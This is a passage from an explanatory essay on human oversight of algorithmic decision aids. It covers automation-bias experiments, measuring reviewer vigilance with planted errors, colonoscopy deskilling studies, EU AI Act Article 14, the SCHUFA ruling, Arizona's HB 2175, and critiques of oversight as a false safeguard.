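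In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested whether it matters what people are held accountable for. Their participants were again students using an imperfect aid on a simulated flight task. Those accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors. Accountability for narrower goals, such as responding quickly or tracking the target well, did not bring the same benefit. Judging dispatch centre staff by the length of their calls may therefore do nothing to make them check the software.

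Jovchevski and colleagues also report that students in that experiment who believed computers make better decisions made more commission errors, but the relationship was fairly weak. Accountability may therefore work mainly by making people look at the other evidence, whatever they think of the computer.

*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes a similar experiment in which 52 students identified targets in simulated combat, with an aid that was right 60 or 80 per cent of the time. Students with the worse aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among those who were accountable. The sample was small for a comparison of four conditions, and the students' careers did not depend on their performance.

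Accountability can also distort decisions. In *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla cite earlier research in which people made worse decisions because they anticipated what a third party would prefer. At a child-protection hotline, a worker who is held accountable only for the serious cases she missed has a strong incentive to escalate nearly all reports. A supervisor could instead ask what she checked and the reasons for her decision, before either of them knows the outcome.

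### What a low override rate can mean

The override rate, the share of recommendations that staff reject, can be low because the system is accurate or because the reviewer is inattentive. It is easy to collect and tempting to use as a measure of vigilance, but it can't distinguish between these causes on its own. The two hypothetical teams below have identical override rates.

| Of 10,000 recommendations | Team A | Team B |
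|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 200 | 1,000 |
| Wrong recommendations overridden | 180 | 150 |
| Right recommendations overridden | 20 | 50 |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% |
| Errors left uncorrected | 20 | 850 |

The rate depends on three unknowns: how often the software is wrong, what share of its errors reviewers catch, and how often reviewers override a correct recommendation.

override rate = error rate × catch rate + (1 − error rate) × needless override rate

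An organisation can measure the catch rate by planting recommendations it knows to be wrong, also called seeded errors, and counting how many the reviewers reject. Airport security software similarly adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. If a hospital planted 50 errors with each team, Team A would catch about 45 and Team B seven or eight. A gap that large would be unlikely to arise by chance, although five planted cases would be too few to judge an individual nurse.

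Adding recommendations known to be right would reveal the needless override rate, which is 0.56 per cent for Team B. The hospital could then estimate how often the software itself is wrong:

error rate = (override rate − needless override rate) ÷ (catch rate − needless override rate) = (2 − 0.56) ÷ (15 − 0.56) ≈ 10%

These calculations work only if the planted errors are about as hard to notice as the real ones. Any team would notice a level 5 for an unconscious patient, so including such easy tests would overstate how many real errors the team catches. Some tests must also be emergencies that the software fails to flag, because the hospital cannot measure omission errors with wrong flags alone. To protect patients, the hospital could use past cases, or reveal each test as soon as the nurse has entered a decision and before anyone acts on it.

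Total scores are a poor substitute for such tests. In Skitka's first flight-simulator experiment, the students with the aid were far less vigilant than those without it, but a supervisor who saw only the total scores would have judged them more vigilant.

Planted cases might also keep reviewers alert by making targets less rare. In the dispatch example, one test call for every 100 real ones would raise the share of unflagged calls that are worth catching from about one in 640 to about one in 87. But Skitka planted errors to measure vigilance and did not test whether planting them for months in a working service would keep reviewers vigilant.

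Testing staff once, during training, is unlikely to be enough. Spatola reports research in which people who had grown used to direct answers from an AI became worse at noticing its later mistakes, even obvious ones.

### Whether reviewers lose their skill

A reviewer who never judges a case unaided may eventually lose the ability to tell when the software is wrong. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

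Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres introduced software that marked suspected growths on the screen. It was on some days and off on others, so the doctors still did some examinations without it. Their detection rate in unassisted examinations fell from 28.4 per cent in the three months before the software arrived (226 of 795) to 22.4 per cent in the three months after (145 of 648). The fall of 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained significant after adjustment for the patients' age and sex.

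The study was observational, and other things changed at the same time. In comments republished by Science Media Centre Spain, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London pointed out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been tired or rushed. Budzyń and colleagues attribute the increase mainly to the suspension of Poland's screening programme, which freed capacity for other patients. Total workload may therefore have risen much less than those numbers did, but the mix of patients may have changed. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the study lacked data on how long the doctors spent withdrawing the instrument, which is when they inspect the bowel.

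The examinations done with the software are another reason for doubt. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of them, a lower rate than they had achieved without the software a few months earlier, though the difference could be chance. In 20 earlier randomised trials, AI raised detection by about 8 percentage points on average. Skill loss could have lowered detection in the assisted examinations too, but so could a change in patients or working conditions that made adenomas harder to find in every examination.

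Much of the fall also came from doctors who had started with unusually high rates. The rate for the five women in the study fell from 37.5 to 22.4 per cent, while the rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2 to 22.4 per cent, a change small enough to be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme results to be followed by more ordinary ones, could explain the large falls at centres that began with the highest rates. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed at about 0.06 per examination.

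A later Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The table shows the share of examinations in which they found a polyp (a growth on the bowel lining) of at least 5 millimetres.

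| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The only statistically significant change was the inexperienced doctors' improvement while they had the AI. This result does not completely contradict the Polish one, because the confidence interval for the experienced doctors is consistent with a fall from 28.3 to about 23 per cent. The trial also excluded smaller polyps, so it could not detect a loss confined to those.

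Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect in Poland may have been temporary, because the Polish doctors were still using AI in other examinations, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Osmani also doubts that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may have changed their habits instead. A doctor used to marks on the screen might search less carefully on a day without them, then recover once the marks are permanently removed.

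Neither study concerns triage, but some precautions are easy to take. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* notes that airline pilots occasionally fly by hand to maintain their skills. *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy*, a position statement from the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy, sets out training for acquiring and maintaining competence with AI. An emergency department could hide the software's suggested triage level for a small random share of patients. Nurses would get practice at triaging unaided and the department would learn how well they do it, but those patients would lose any benefit the software brings.

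### The European duty of human oversight

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Point 5(d) of its Annex III list of high-risk uses covers systems that evaluate and classify emergency calls, dispatch or prioritize police, firefighters or medical aid, or triage emergency patients. Software that ranks waiting ambulance patients, as in the Swedish trial, appears to fall within this entry. The entry does not cover a platform's review of its users' posts or a company's security alerts.

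The duty itself is in the European Commission's *Article 14*, which reproduces the Act's text as of 27 July 2026. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, has to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider must also supply it to the deployer, the organisation that uses it, in a way that enables the people overseeing it to do the following, as appropriate and proportionate:

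- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for malfunctions
- "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output, which the Act calls automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely.

Article 14 names over-reliance but not the opposite error. A hospital whose nurses ignored accurate warnings could satisfy the clause on automation bias completely.

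Awareness is also a weak remedy, as the mixed results of training and general warnings suggest. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias, and that the awareness requirement is hard to enforce. A regulator can check that a manual mentions automation bias, but not easily whether a nurse keeps it in mind while working. The share of planted errors that nurses catch would be firmer evidence.

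According to the compliance guide *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)*, Article 26(2) requires deployers to choose overseers with competence, training and authority. These partly determine whether a reviewer can disagree with an AI recommendation, but the Act sets no minimum time per case, so a deployer could give a well-trained and fully authorised reviewer 29 seconds for each.

For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. Separate verification prevents one reviewer from following the other, but both can still repeat the software's mistake if they start from its match. The requirement does not apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

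None of these duties applies yet. They were due to apply to high-risk uses under Annex III from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them shortly before that date. *Article 14*, a separately published copy of the provision, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I, which covers AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

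### When a score is itself the decision

European data-protection law already applies to some scoring systems. With limited exceptions, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation might think it can avoid this rule by having a person sign off each score.

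The EU's Court of Justice narrowed that loophole on 7 December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. The agency gave the applicant the score and outlined its method in general terms, but it withheld the details and maintained that the lender had made the decision. The Court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. Otherwise the applicant could be left without an explanation, because the agency would deny making a decision and the lender could not explain the score.

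The ruling concerned credit, and it is unclear how far it applies to triage. A hospital that calculates its own scores differs from a lender that buys them, and Article 22 allows exceptions, for example where a law authorises the automated decision and protects the person's interests. Still, the reasoning suggests that a human signature on a decision does not prove that a human made it.

The Court did not say how much reliance counts as drawing strongly on a score. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal almost every time. High agreement between staff and the score would not alone prove strong reliance, so a hotline that wanted to know whether its staff draw strongly on the score would have to record some of their first judgements before they see it.

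### Arizona's rule on insurance denials

Arizona's HB 2175, a state law in effect since July 2026, applies when a health plan wants to deny a claim, or refuse advance approval of a treatment, as not medically necessary. As Knight describes the law, a medical director must first review the denial individually, exercise independent medical judgement and not rely solely on a recommendation from another source.

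The word "individually" seems to rule out approving denials in batches. The rule covers only decisions against the patient, so software can still recommend approvals without a doctor looking at each one. That concentrates doctors' time on the mistakes most likely to deprive someone of care.

But the word "solely" makes the requirement easy to meet. A director who opens the file, sees nothing alarming and accepts the recommendation has relied on something besides the software, even if she would have approved almost any denial. Like the European duty, the requirements Knight lists set no minimum time for the review.

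Knight also argues that insurers should be able to recreate the exact data, rules and recommendation behind each past decision. Many can show only that someone looked at a case. A fuller record would let an auditor judge the director by what she could have known at the time and check whether the recommendation was based on outdated information, but it would not show how carefully she read the recommendation.

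### Oversight as a shield for bad systems

Some critics think that oversight rules can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and argued that people are generally unable to do what such policies expect of them, so the policies provide a false sense of security. An agency can adopt a flawed or controversial algorithm because a person will check its output, and both the agency and the vendor can then avoid responsibility when the check fails. Spatola similarly warns that oversight can become "procedural theater".

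Green would instead put the burden on the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public could then review that case, and the agency could not go ahead without democratic approval.

Madeleine Clare Elish objects that when a complex automated system fails, the nearest human may bear the moral and legal responsibility, even if that person had little power to prevent the failure. In a 2019 paper quoted by The Straits Times, she uses the term "moral crumple zone" for this, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. For example, an investigator who sees only the nurse's name beside an incorrect triage level of 4 can easily overestimate her part in the error.

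The same arrangement may make the nurse feel less responsible beforehand. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* warns that a decision aid can become a "moral buffer" between people and the consequences of their decisions. Staff could then check recommendations less because the computer seems to have made the decision, and still be blamed for errors because they signed off on it.

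There is still a good case for keeping human review. People often have evidence that the software lacks, and Allegheny County's screeners used theirs to investigate many families whose scores were mistakenly low. Tucker points out that a biased AI, left unsupervised, could repeat its mistakes on a massive scale. A person can also listen to a patient's objection and reconsider, which matters even when the software is more accurate on average.

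These arguments support review that has been shown to work, which is close to what Green asks for. The Swedish dispatchers' overrides made their decisions slightly worse on the trial's measure, so having a person involved does not guarantee better decisions. Green's requirement would be difficult for a small hotline with few known outcomes, but it can still plant test cases and record how long its staff spend on each report. If those records show that a worker had 29 seconds to read a report, an inquiry into a missed case should begin with whoever set her workload.
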